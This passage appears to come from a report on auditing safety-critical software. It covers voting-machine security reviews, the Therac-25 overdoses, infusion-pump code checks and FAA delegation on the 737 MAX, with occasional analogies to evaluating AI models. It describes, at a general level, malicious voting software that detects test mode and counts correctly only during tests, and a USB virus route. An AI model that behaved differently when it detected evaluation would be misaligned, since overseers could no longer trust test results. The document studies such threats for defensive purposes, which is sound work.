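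The team reviewing Diebold's documents had the worst delay. The technical papers Diebold had given the laboratories arrived on 13 July, more than a month late and a week before the deadline. Hoke and Kettyle (2007) explain in *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System* that they spent most of their time on user manuals and the laboratories' reports instead.

### The flaws

All three systems had similar weaknesses:

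| | Diebold | Hart | Sequoia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | One password was "diebold" | A whole county shared one secret key, stored in polling-place devices | The software "encrypted" a password by adding three letters to it |
| A way in | Errors in the code that reads memory cards | Devices accepted new software without checking who sent it | A doctored memory cartridge could replace the machine's software |
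| How an attack could spread | By memory card, through the county's computer | By network cable, through the county's computer | By USB drive and cartridge, through the county's computer |

The password examples come from *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, a set of slides by Wagner, who led the code and document reviews. Diebold's and Hart's machines also failed to protect ballot secrecy. Diebold's stored votes in the order people cast them, with the time of each, so an official who knew the order of voters could work out how each had voted.

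The Sequoia red team built a working virus. In the team's scenario, an attacker leaves a doctored USB drive among those the county office uses. When someone plugs it into the county's computer, Windows automatically runs the program on it. The virus then copies itself onto the cartridges that prepare voting machines for the election, and each cartridge installs malicious software in a machine.

Before an election, officials checked each machine with sample votes. Sequoia's machine had a mode for this test. According to the UC Santa Barbara Computer Security Group's *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*, malicious software could read which mode was on, count correctly in test mode, and change votes on election day. Volkswagen's software had to infer that a test was under way, while software on Sequoia's machine could check the mode setting.

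Most of the flaws were ordinary programming and design mistakes. Blaze saw no sign of malice in the code, but pointed out that a well-disguised back door would be almost impossible to find. He added that the flaws made a back door largely unnecessary for anyone who wanted to cheat.

### Why the laboratories had passed them

Hoke and Kettyle compared the reports of the two laboratories that tested Diebold's system. Wyle, which tested the voting machines and their firmware, described its methods and results in detail. It also listed parts of the federal standards it had not tested, including one on protecting votes and audit records from tampering during an election. Its code review relied heavily on automated tools that looked for breaches of coding rules.

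CIBER, which tested the software on the county's computer, wrote a 16-page report that mostly restated the standards. Hoke and Kettyle could not tell from the report what CIBER had tested or whether it had tested enough. Federal officials had already refused CIBER interim accreditation in 2006 because it could not document that it was carrying out all the required tests.

The standards were also part of the problem. In *Are Your Votes Really Counted?*, Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues (2008) note that both systems they examined officially complied with at least one coding standard, but that such standards were not written with security in mind. A standard might require a program to check the size of incoming data before copying it into memory. In one system, the programmers compared the size of the data with itself, so the check could never fail, but a laboratory working through a list could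 still count the requirement as met.

In other cases the laboratories missed violations of the standards they were supposed to apply. Sequoia's machine contained an interpreter, which runs commands supplied from outside. The 2002 federal standards prohibited interpreters except under special safeguards. One of the interpreter's commands could reset a vote counter that Sequoia had described as tamper-proof.

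Hiring an independent reviewer isn't always enough. Pacific Design Engineering had evaluated Sequoia's system for Alameda County and called it "inherently secure", partly because the voting machine did not run a well-known operating system that attackers could study. The red team found that the machine's unusual system had a simple memory layout, which made the team's attack easier to build.

The university teams probably did better because they had a different task. A laboratory checks whether a product meets each listed requirement, while a red team tries any method it can to make the product fail. The university teams also combined skilled attackers with access to both source code and working machines, and they could draw on the published work on Diebold. Nobody has separated the effects of these advantages, so the California results are not a clean test of whether laboratories paid by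 manufacturers are too lenient.

### Approval withdrawn and returned with conditions

On 3 August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and immediately reapproved them with conditions. Counties could use only one Diebold or Sequoia touch-screen machine per polling place, mainly for voters with disabilities. They could also use these machines for early voting. They had to hand-count every vote cast on them, using the paper records the machines printed. Hart's machines could stay in general use under stricter security and auditing rules. The trade magazine Government Technology reported that the decision affected 21 of California's 58 counties most.

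The hand count would catch a machine that printed one vote and stored another, but it would not catch every attack. Balzarotti and colleagues describe malicious software that waits for the voter to leave, cancels the printed choices, and then prints and stores different ones. Allowing only one machine per polling place limited how many votes such an attack could change.

ES&S, another voting machine maker, did not agree to take part until 25 June. By then there was too little time to review its InkaVote Plus system, used in Los Angeles County, and Bowen withdrew the system's approval as well. Reviewers examined it that autumn, and Bowen approved it with conditions in January 2008.

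In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, Schneier called the schedule ridiculous and warned that a maker could avoid embarrassment by delivering its worst code late. The ES&S decision gave makers a reason not to withhold a whole system. But Diebold's technical papers were also late, and California approved its system on the same day as the others. An inspection rule should specify what happens if part of the material is missing. A simple version would pause the review schedule until the maker has delivered everything, although Bowen could not have done this without missing her legal deadline.

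### A second state checks the result

Ohio's EVEREST study, also in 2007, repeated much of the exercise. Three groups of security researchers had nine weeks with the source code and equipment for most of the systems used in the state, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *EVEREST Report* (2017). They examined systems from ES&S, Hart and Premier, the new name for Diebold's voting business. In December the state announced that the researchers had found "critical security failures".

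EVEREST supports California's findings on Hart and Diebold and extends them to ES&S. The Santa Barbara group that had attacked Sequoia's machines in California attacked ES&S's in Ohio, and found the same kinds of error and another route for a virus. The two studies were not fully independent, because Blaze and the Santa Barbara group worked on both. A group with different habits might have found other flaws or judged these less severe, but the attacks worked on real machines, and that result does not depend on anyone's judgement.

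### Were the tests unfair?

The makers objected that no real attacker would have such good access. ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security* reports that Hart complained of "unfettered access" to its documents and code, and that Sequoia called the tests unrealistic. The reviewers had deliberately assumed that an attacker might know everything about the system, because an attacker may be an insider and code can leak, as Diebold's already had. Horning's *EVoting* (2007) quotes Matt Bishop, who led the red teams, arguing that a well-funded group with years between elections could do considerably better than his teams had done in five weeks.

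The other main objection, which was true, was that the red teams ignored the locks, seals and rules that protect machines in a real election. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) states that they made no assumptions about these safeguards. The teams described what an attacker would need but did not estimate how likely an attack was to succeed.

The reviewers had a good reply about seals. The Sequoia team easily got past seals fitted by the maker's own staff, and reached other parts by removing a few screws. Machines were also often kept for a week or more before an election in places such as school gyms or officials' garages. But nobody had tested the procedures of a well-run county, which might have stopped some of the attacks. The Hart code team declined to judge whether California should keep using the system, because that also depended on procedures, so Bowen had to decide herself.

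AI developers can make a similar complaint when evaluators test a model without its filters. Evaluators can respond by testing the model with and without the filters and reporting the two results separately. California's review included only the equivalent of the test without filters.

County officials had more practical complaints. Some suspected that Bowen had designed the tests to get rid of touch screens, according to the San Francisco Chronicle, and Napa County's registrar said a full hand count could take weeks. Stephen Weir, who ran elections in Contra Costa County, told the Los Angeles Times there was too little time to print all the extra paper ballots. These complaints were about the remedy and do not weaken the findings.

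### A flaw is not evidence of a stolen election

None of these studies showed that anyone had used the flaws to change an election. The reviewers examined what an attacker could do. To find out whether someone did tamper with a particular election, investigators need records from that election, and malicious software may have altered the electronic ones.

An election in Sarasota County, Florida, shows why the two questions need separate answers. In a 2006 congressional race decided by 369 votes, 17,846 ballots cast on ES&S machines, 14.9% of the total, showed no vote for either candidate. Experts who reviewed the source code for the state found security flaws but concluded that the software had not caused the missing votes. Many researchers blame a confusing screen layout that led voters to overlook the race. The machines had no paper record, so nobody could check what the voters had seen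 and chosen.

Bishop and Wagner (2007) conclude in *Risks of E-voting* that without audits of paper records, officials may be unable to rebut a suspicion of tampering. A published list of flaws can feed such suspicions even if the election was honest.

### Diebold leaves North Carolina

In California, voting machine makers that refused to cooperate could lose their approval. Diebold gave up the North Carolina market after the state passed a strict law in 2005. It did so after a voting machine in Carteret County ran out of memory and lost more than 4,400 votes. The law required makers to place all the software in their systems, including the source code, in escrow with a neutral third party, so that the state and others named in the law could have it examined. Makers also had to name the programmers.

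Diebold asked a court to protect it from the law's penalties, arguing that it could not hand over code belonging to other companies, such as Microsoft's Windows, or name everyone who had worked on it. A judge dismissed the case in November 2005. The state's election board certified Diebold's system anyway, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, challenged that decision. In late December Diebold withdrew from the state.

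The law kept out a maker that would not comply, but it left North Carolina's counties with a single supplier, ES&S. Diebold's difficulty with Windows was also real, and trading firms faced a similar one when their vendors kept code secret. A law could require makers to escrow all the code they wrote and list the exact version of any software they bought from others. Reviewers would then at least know which parts they had not seen.

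### A court-ordered examination in Georgia

Voters in Georgia got access through a lawsuit, *Curling v. Raffensperger*, which they and an election-security group filed in 2017. In 2019 Judge Amy Totenberg barred the state from using its paperless Diebold machines after that year. Georgia replaced them with Dominion machines that print a paper ballot with the voter's choices in text and in a QR code. The scanner reads the votes from the QR code, which voters can't read.

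The court let the plaintiffs' expert, Alex Halderman, examine a Dominion machine. He had been on the team that read Diebold's code in California. He and a colleague, Drew Springall, had 12 weeks with the equipment and worked without Dominion's source code. They found ways to install malicious software that could change the QR codes. They finished their report in July 2021.

The court kept the report secret for almost two years. Other states used the same machine, but their officials learned of the flaws only in June 2022, when the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory. CISA confirmed the vulnerabilities and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election. The secrecy probably made it harder for attackers to copy the methods, but it also delayed the people who could have protected the machines.

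Dominion then commissioned a review from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE judged the attacks infeasible in practice, but its conclusion depended on the assumption that officials strictly controlled access to the equipment. That safeguard had already failed in the same state in January 2021, when outsiders entered an election office in Coffee County, Georgia, and copied its voting software.

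Georgia decided not to install Dominion's updated software before the 2024 election. In March 2025 Judge Totenberg dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of personal injury that a federal court requires. The lawsuit gave experts access to the voting machine but did not force the state to repair it.

### Switzerland publishes its code

In February 2019 Swiss Post published the source code of a new internet voting system, built by the Spanish company Scytl, and invited hackers to attack the system for four weeks. Researchers had to register and accept conditions to get the code, but copies soon circulated elsewhere. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague studied one of these copies and announced a serious flaw in March.

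The system shuffled the encrypted votes so that nobody could link a vote to a voter. It then produced a mathematical proof that the shuffle had not added, removed or changed any votes. The proof was reliable only if the program chose certain numbers so that nobody knew a hidden relationship between them, and the code did not guarantee this. An insider who knew the relationship could change votes and still produce a proof that passed every check.

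Swiss Post said that experts had identified the error in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. No election had used the new version. But researchers soon found another flaw that also affected the older system, which several cantons used. Swiss Post withdrew that system before the vote in May 2019. The authorities found no sign that anyone had manipulated earlier votes. Swiss Post later took over development and published the code of a rebuilt system, and trials resumed in 2023.

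Publishing the code brought in specialists whom Swiss Post might not have thought to hire, and within weeks they found a fault that the maker had left in place for two years. Publication works less well for code that few people are able or willing to read. An AI company could also publish the code around its model, but publishing the weights would be far riskier, because the company could never withdraw them.

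### Federal certification in 2026

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a US government agency, now certifies voting systems and accredits the laboratories that test them. Makers still choose and pay the laboratory. The federal standards are voluntary. Each state decides whether to require certification and whether to add its own tests, as California does.

The current standards, adopted in 2021, require every voting system to be "software independent", meaning that an undetected error in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. A system can usually meet this requirement by using paper ballots that voters can check and officials can audit. The EAC first certified a system under these standards, made by Hart, in July 2025, so most machines in use in 2026 had been certified under older standards. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the EAC to rescind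 certifications based on older standards and to stop most use of QR codes and barcodes for counting votes. Courts have blocked parts of the wider order.

Neither a laboratory nor a second team will find every flaw, so software independence provides another way to notice a wrong result. Some uses of AI allow the same approach. If a model approves payments, an auditor can compare them with the invoices without knowing anything about the model. Where nobody can check a model's work in this way, as with much of the advice it gives in private conversations, auditors have to rely more on evaluating the model itself.

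## Reviewing safety evidence in place of code: medical devices

The researchers who found the flaws in voting machines had read the source code. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, usually does not read a device's source code before allowing its sale. Its staff review the maker's account of how the software works, what could go wrong and how the maker tested it. Aviation authorities delegate much of this kind of review to the manufacturer's own employees. Reviewing evidence takes far fewer people than reading code, but it works only if the maker has looked for the right dangers and reported them honestly.

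### What the FDA reviews and what it can demand

Most devices that need FDA review go through premarket notification, in which the maker shows that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers, need full approval based on evidence about the device itself.

It is hard to compare a new device with an older one when software has replaced a mechanical part. Both the software and the part may prevent an overdose, but they fail in different ways. In *Trustworthy Medical Device Software*, Fu (2011) urged the FDA to clarify what "equivalent" means in such cases and to have experts independent of the manufacturer review device software.

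The FDA can require a maker to supply any information beyond the usual documents that it needs to decide whether a device is equivalent, and its rules make no exception for source code. A maker that refuses may be denied clearance. However, Congress has told the agency to request only what it needs and to choose the least burdensome way of getting it, so the FDA would struggle to justify demanding every maker's code. Its inspectors can also enter factories and copy the design and test records that makers must keep, but FDA employees who disclose trade secrets commit a crime.

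Once a device is on sale, the maker must investigate failures that cause or could cause serious harm. The FDA may run its own investigation if it doubts the maker's, according to an article excerpted in GrammaTech's *FDA’s Use of CodeSonar® Detailed in Embedded Systems Design*. In 2004 the agency set up a forensic software unit, whose staff included mathematicians, computer scientists and a physicist (KFF Health News' *FDA Finds Many Possibly Life-Threatening Medical Equipment Malfunctions Result From Software Problems*).

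Patients have a harder time getting the code. The Software Freedom Law Center, which campaigned for open device software, complained that neither patients nor their doctors could examine the programs in implants. In 2008 the Supreme Court also barred most state-law damages claims over devices with full FDA approval. People suing Toyota obtained its engine code through state-law damages claims.

### Therac-25

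The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died of complications. The fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), is based on lawsuits and regulators' records.

The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, using about 100 times the current of electron treatment, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the resulting radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the high-current beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it could hit the patient at nearly full strength.

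An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off in such cases. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, which one programmer had written over several years by adapting older code. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

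A typical treatment dose is about 200 rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation.

| Accident | Estimated dose in rads | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Blamed a switch, but could not reproduce the failure |
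| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but probably lower than in 1987 | Wrote that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the injury |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 in AECL's re-creation | Reproduced the fault once the hospital had explained how |
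| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Found another software fault |

AECL told the hospitals in Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no similar cases, although it had already investigated the one in Hamilton. After changing the switch, it claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Yakima's staff later cited this claim as one reason they had not suspected an overdose in 1985.

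### Eight seconds, and every 256th pass

In both Tyler accidents, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The software then went wrong as follows:

1. When she first reached the bottom of the screen, the software treated her entries as complete. One routine began setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
2. The routine was supposed to watch for corrections during that time. But it cleared the flag that told it to do so after setting the first magnet, and ignored anything she changed later.
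3. She corrected the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up. A separate routine read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. The beam settings were now for X-rays and the turntable was set for electrons. No part of the program compared the two.

The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was far too low, because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. In the March accident, the operator pressed a key to continue, as she had done after many harmless stoppages, and the machine fired again. She and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out that the error depended on typing speed. AECL's engineer had been entering the data too slowly to trigger it.

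The Therac-20 had the same error. At the University of Chicago, new students kept blowing the machine's fuses by editing entries in unusual ways, but its hardware always prevented the beam from reaching a patient.

The 1987 accident in Yakima had a different cause. While an operator prepared a treatment, the software repeatedly ran a setup routine that added 1 to a counter. Another routine checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator had left the turntable in a position meant for using an ordinary light to line up the patient. He gave the command to proceed at the moment the counter reached zero, and the beam came on. AECL fixed this by making the routine set the counter to a fixed nonzero number instead of adding to it.

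A reviewer who followed the turntable check through the source code could well have noticed the counter. The timing error would have been much harder to see because it involved several routines running at once and sharing data.

### What the regulators asked for

The FDA had required only premarket notification for the Therac-25. Until 1990, hospitals had no duty to report accidents to the agency, so it depended on manufacturers to pass reports on. Canada's radiation regulator acted earlier than the FDA, asking AECL in November 1985 to make the machine stop treatment completely after a dose fault and to add an independent check on the turntable. AECL reduced the number of times an operator could press "proceed" from five to three, but did not add the check.

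An independent turntable check would probably have prevented the 1987 overdose. It might not have helped in Tyler, where the turntable was in the position the operator had last requested. Stopping treatment completely could at least have spared the March patient his second dose.

Texas officials told the FDA about the Tyler accidents, and its demands became steadily more specific:

- **2 May 1986:** The FDA declared the machine defective and required a plan to correct it. It also made AECL write to hospitals again, because the company had told them to disable the up-arrow key without explaining the danger.
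- **23 July 1986:** It asked how AECL developed its software and requested a documented test plan. AECL answered in September that no single test plan existed.
- **11 December 1986:** It required clearer warnings, a complete stop after dose faults, and rigorous testing after every software change.
- **10 February 1987:** After the second Yakima accident, it told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine use and to add a hardware interlock for the turntable.
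- **26 May 1987:** It approved the plan, subject to final tests and an independent safety analysis.

Reviewers did catch some mistakes by reading documents. One FDA reviewer noticed that AECL's results appeared to show that a repair had failed. AECL said a technician had filled in the form wrongly. Still, an FDA official wrote in February 1987 that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail.

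AECL refused to show hospitals the source code, but hired a consultant to inspect parts of it for the safety analysis. The consultant found no incorrect path through the routines that scanned the beam and selected its energy. Because the code was complex and time was short, the inspection gave little confidence in these routines, and AECL added hardware interlocks for both functions. Leveson and Turner question how the consultant could be sure even of the simpler routines. The inspection was still useful because it identified the functions that needed safeguards beyond the software.

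### Infusion pumps and the offer to check their code

An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a set rate. From 2005 to 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of injuries, deaths and other problems associated with pumps, and makers carried out 87 recalls, according to FDA's *White Paper* (2010). The agency put 14 of these in its most serious class. American hospitals and other health facilities had over two million pumps in 2006, so the FDA received roughly one report a year for every 180 pumps. A report does not prove that the pump was at fault, but many problems go unreported.

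The FDA concluded that many of the problems came from poor design and that dealing with them case by case had not worked. In April 2010 it proposed asking makers for more detailed design and risk information. It also warned that it might withhold clearance until it had inspected a maker's factory.

As part of the same initiative, the FDA offered makers voluntary static analysis of their source code before they applied for clearance. The agency's experts could help a maker find and fix errors before reviewing its device, but the maker would also be revealing those errors to its regulator.

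The FDA's laboratory had already used such tools after devices failed. Medical Design Briefs' *Static Analysis Helps FDA Investigate Infusion Pump Defects* describes the lab's examination of a widely used device with 200,000 lines of code. The maker had found 118 bugs through complaints, and the tool detected 82 of them, about 70%. It also found 45 errors that nobody had reported. If it caught 70% of the unreported errors too, there were about 65 in all and it missed about 20. This is a rough guess, because bugs that users notice may differ from the rest. An executive of GrammaTech, which sells the tool, wrote the article.

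In what may be the same case, Mobility Engineering's *Static Analysis* reports that the FDA's laboratory found more than 100 defects in 210 person-hours. That is about five weeks of work for one engineer. A regulator could spend that long on a suspect device but not on every new one.

### What the tools catch and what they miss

Static analysis is good at finding places where a program misuses memory. In one case that Fu describes, a pump's software wrote data beyond the memory set aside for that data, and the pump shut down. The patient did not get enough of the drug, suffered rising pressure in the skull and was later declared brain-dead. Static analysis can also find contradictory conditions and some of the timing errors that arise when routines share data, as they did in the Therac-25.

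Static analysis tools also raise false alarms and miss real errors. *Leveraging static code analysis for medical device software* (Embedded Computing Design, 2010) explains that their designers have to compromise, because a tool that reports every problem may bury the real ones in false alarms, while a very accurate one may find only a few kinds of error. Developers can reduce both weaknesses by adjusting the tool to their own program. *A Formal Methods-based verification approach to medical device software analysis* (Jones, Jetley and Abraham, 2010) points out that more mathematical methods can prove that a program is free of certain errors. But the proof covers only the errors on a defined list.

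A program can be free of all these errors and still do the wrong thing. Fu argues that most problems with device software start before anyone writes code, when the maker decides what the device should do and how people will use it. One patient with an implanted drug pump died after a health worker set the interval between doses to 20 minutes instead of 20 hours, which delivered the drug 60 times too fast. A tool that looks for programming errors would not flag either interval.

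In *Formal Verification of Medical Device User Interfaces Using PVS* (2014), Masci, Zhang and colleagues looked for this kind of fault in the source code of a real pump. Two of the researchers worked at the FDA. The pump accepted numbers up to 1,200. Each time a nurse pressed a digit, it multiplied the number on the display by ten and added the digit. Once the display had reached 100, it ignored the decimal point, because numbers that large could not have a fraction. A nurse who typed 100.1 therefore saw 1, 10, 100 and then 1,001. The pump gave no warning that it had registered a number ten times too large.

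The researchers found this by translating the code into mathematical statements and checking these against principles for safe design, such as giving users proper feedback. They then generated sequences of key presses that confirmed the faults on the device. Some of the same sequences exposed similar faults in another maker's pump. Ordinary static analysis would probably have missed the problem, because the code ran as written. The researchers could find it only because they had stated what a safe pump should do.

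### Model pump software and safety arguments

The FDA tried to give makers such a statement. Its laboratory worked with the University of Pennsylvania and the Fraunhofer Center in Maryland to develop the Generic Infusion Pump, a public set of hazards, safety requirements and software models for pumps that deliver pain medication. Makers can adapt it to check their own designs. A maker builds a mathematical model of the pump, checks it against the requirements, and then derives the program from the model. The FDA says engineers can then prove that the program conforms to the model. Because the material is public, researchers can look for missing hazards without seeing any company's code. But if the shared list omits a hazard, several companies' pumps could lack protection against it.

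In draft guidance from 2010 and final guidance from 2014, the FDA also asked pump makers to organise their evidence as a safety assurance case. This is a structured argument that the device is safe enough for its intended use. It divides a main claim into narrower ones and supports each with evidence.

For example, a maker might claim that its pump does not deliver more of a drug than the nurse intended. That claim depends on narrower ones, including that the pump registers the number the nurse types and that the motor delivers that amount. If the only evidence for the claim about typing is tests with whole numbers, an FDA reviewer can see the gap and ask about decimals. The same gap would be easy to overlook in a pile of separate test reports.

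A safety case can also make weak evidence look convincing, because its writers set out to show that the product is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. AECL's 1983 analysis had much the same weakness. A regulator can guard against this by having someone argue that the product is unsafe, and by requiring makers to list their assumptions and the evidence against each claim.

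It is hard to tell how much the pump initiative achieved, because the FDA changed several things at once and the number of reports also depends on how willing people are to report. Software problems still occur. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Recall* places a recall of Baxter's Spectrum pumps in the most serious class.

### The rules in 2026

The FDA still does not routinely ask for source code. Its 2023 guidance on device software sets two levels of documentation. Every maker should describe the software, its requirements and structure, the risks, the testing, and any known bugs left unfixed. If a failure could probably kill or seriously injure someone, the maker should add a detailed design and the full results of tests on individual parts of the program. Makers must judge this danger without counting safeguards, so they cannot use an interlock to justify the lower level. Guidance is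 not binding, but a maker that ignores it must satisfy the FDA another way.

Cybersecurity rules are stricter because Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. Fu had quoted testimony that a computer worm had infected at least 300 devices from one maker. The witness's team contacted the maker and the hospitals, and was told that regulations required 90 days' notice before anyone could remove the worm. Makers of devices that can connect to the internet must now provide updates and have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale. They must also give the FDA a list of the device's software components, including those from other companies. If a flaw appears in a common component, the maker can quickly identify the affected devices. The list does not show flaws in the maker's own code, for which the FDA recommends static analysis and attempts to break into the device.

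The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, many of them for reading medical images. For these devices, source code matters less than the data and the measured performance. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommends that makers describe how they collected the training and test data, keep the two separate, and report results for different groups of patients.

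Makers often want to retrain a model after it goes on sale, and a new application for each version would take months. The same 2022 law lets the FDA approve planned changes in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes, how they will be made and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

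Suppose a hospital program looks for strokes in brain scans and finds 180 of the 200 strokes in a test set. The maker plans to retrain it with images from a new type of scanner. The plan could allow release only if the new version finds at least 180 strokes in a comparable set and raises no more false alarms. But the new version could meet both conditions by improving on new scanners while getting worse on old ones. A good plan would therefore set a minimum standard for each type of scanner and specify what the maker will do if a version fails.

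A maker cannot use the plan to give the device a new purpose, such as finding tumours. It also cannot use the retrained version as the standard of comparison for its next device. It must use the version that the FDA reviewed, which prevents a series of small changes from lowering the standard. The FDA doesn't check each update before release, so it relies on the maker to run the promised tests and keep records that an inspector can examine.

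This approach suits a stroke detector because the detector performs one task and doctors can usually establish the right answer. The developer of a general-purpose AI model could also commit to tests before each update, but could not list every use the tests would need to cover.

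## Delegating the review to the manufacturer: aircraft software

The FDA leaves the testing of device software to the maker and reviews the results. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, delegates much of the review as well. The manufacturer's employees check that the design meets the rules and sign off on it on the FAA's behalf. Airliners have become extremely safe under this system, but in 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a software function repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA had approved the function without fully understanding it.

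### From requirement to code to test

Makers normally get aircraft software approved by following DO-178C, a standard that regulators and industry wrote together. The first edition dates from 1982, and regulators recognised the current one in 2013 (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA). The standard lists objectives to meet and evidence to keep, but largely leaves the methods to the developer.

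The number of objectives that apply depends on the harm the software could do. Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* defines a catastrophic failure, the worst category, as one that could prevent continued safe flight and landing.

| Level | Worst effect if the software misbehaves | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
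| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Discomfort, possibly injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Some inconvenience | 26 | No minimum share of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

The developer breaks each requirement for the aircraft system into more detailed software requirements, writes code for them, and records which lines and tests belong to each one. An auditor can follow a requirement to its code and test results, or trace a line of code back to its requirement. A secret command like the one in the dishonest shop scale would stand out because no requirement led to it. Volkswagen's test-recognition function had its own documentation, so it might have passed this check unless an auditor asked why it was required.

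### The coverage test at level A

Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the measure for level A, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

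Take the spoilers, panels on the wings that help an aircraft slow down after landing. Suppose the software should extend them if the wheels are carrying weight and the pilot has either armed the spoilers or selected reverse thrust. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Weight on wheels | Spoilers armed | Reverse thrust | Extend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
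| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, tests 1 and 3 only in the arming, and tests 3 and 4 only in the reverse thrust. The two tests in each pair give different outcomes, so each condition affects the outcome on its own. If the programmer had forgotten reverse thrust, test 4 would fail. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy the coverage rule for level B, because they produce both outcomes, but they would not reveal the omission.

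Testing every combination would take eight tests here. With 36 conditions, it would take about 69 billion tests, or 22 years at 100 tests a second, whereas as few as 37 tests can satisfy the level A rule. Decisions that large are rare, but they do occur. Hayhurst and colleagues report that of some 20,000 logical expressions from five airborne systems, about 80% had a single condition and two had 36 or more.

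Full test coverage doesn't show that the requirements are right. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw, and its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust for about nine seconds because the wheels had not yet met its conditions for being on the ground. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The software had followed its specification. Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process and on the system requirements it receives, so a mistake in either can go undetected by every later check.

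### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA usually reviews a software project in four stages: the plans, the development, the testing, and the finished product. Reviewers sample the records at each stage. The developer must submit only a plan, a list identifying the exact software, and a final summary, but must keep the other records, including the source code, available for inspection. Aviation regulators therefore have the access to source code that the CFTC failed to obtain for trading programs, though they rarely need to read much of it.

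The reviewer often works for the manufacturer. American law lets the FAA delegate inspections and approvals to qualified private persons, and Boeing has a unit for this work. The fullest account of how the unit handled the 737 MAX is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit. The FAA office overseeing it had 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes.

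There is a reasonable case for delegation. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any outsider, and the FAA could hardly hire another 1,500 specialists. Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate in a similar way. When the panel reported, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. Training, maintenance and accident investigation also contribute to this record, so it doesn't prove that delegation is safe, but it does make it hard to argue that delegation is reckless.

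The panel concluded that delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. In the MAX project, the FAA delegated too much. It first delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans, and later delegated others it had meant to keep. It also delegated safety documents for the function that later played a part in both crashes. The panel saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing's reviewers, who had to try to resolve any problem within the company before taking it to the FAA's experts.

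### How MCAS changed

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer. When a sensor on the side of the nose showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

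Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020)). On each flight, one sensor gave a false reading and MCAS responded as designed. According to Indonesia's final accident report, the Lion Air sensor read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, and each time it activated again.

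The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the problems with MCAS lay in Boeing's assumptions and in what the company had told the FAA, and no investigation blamed a coding error.

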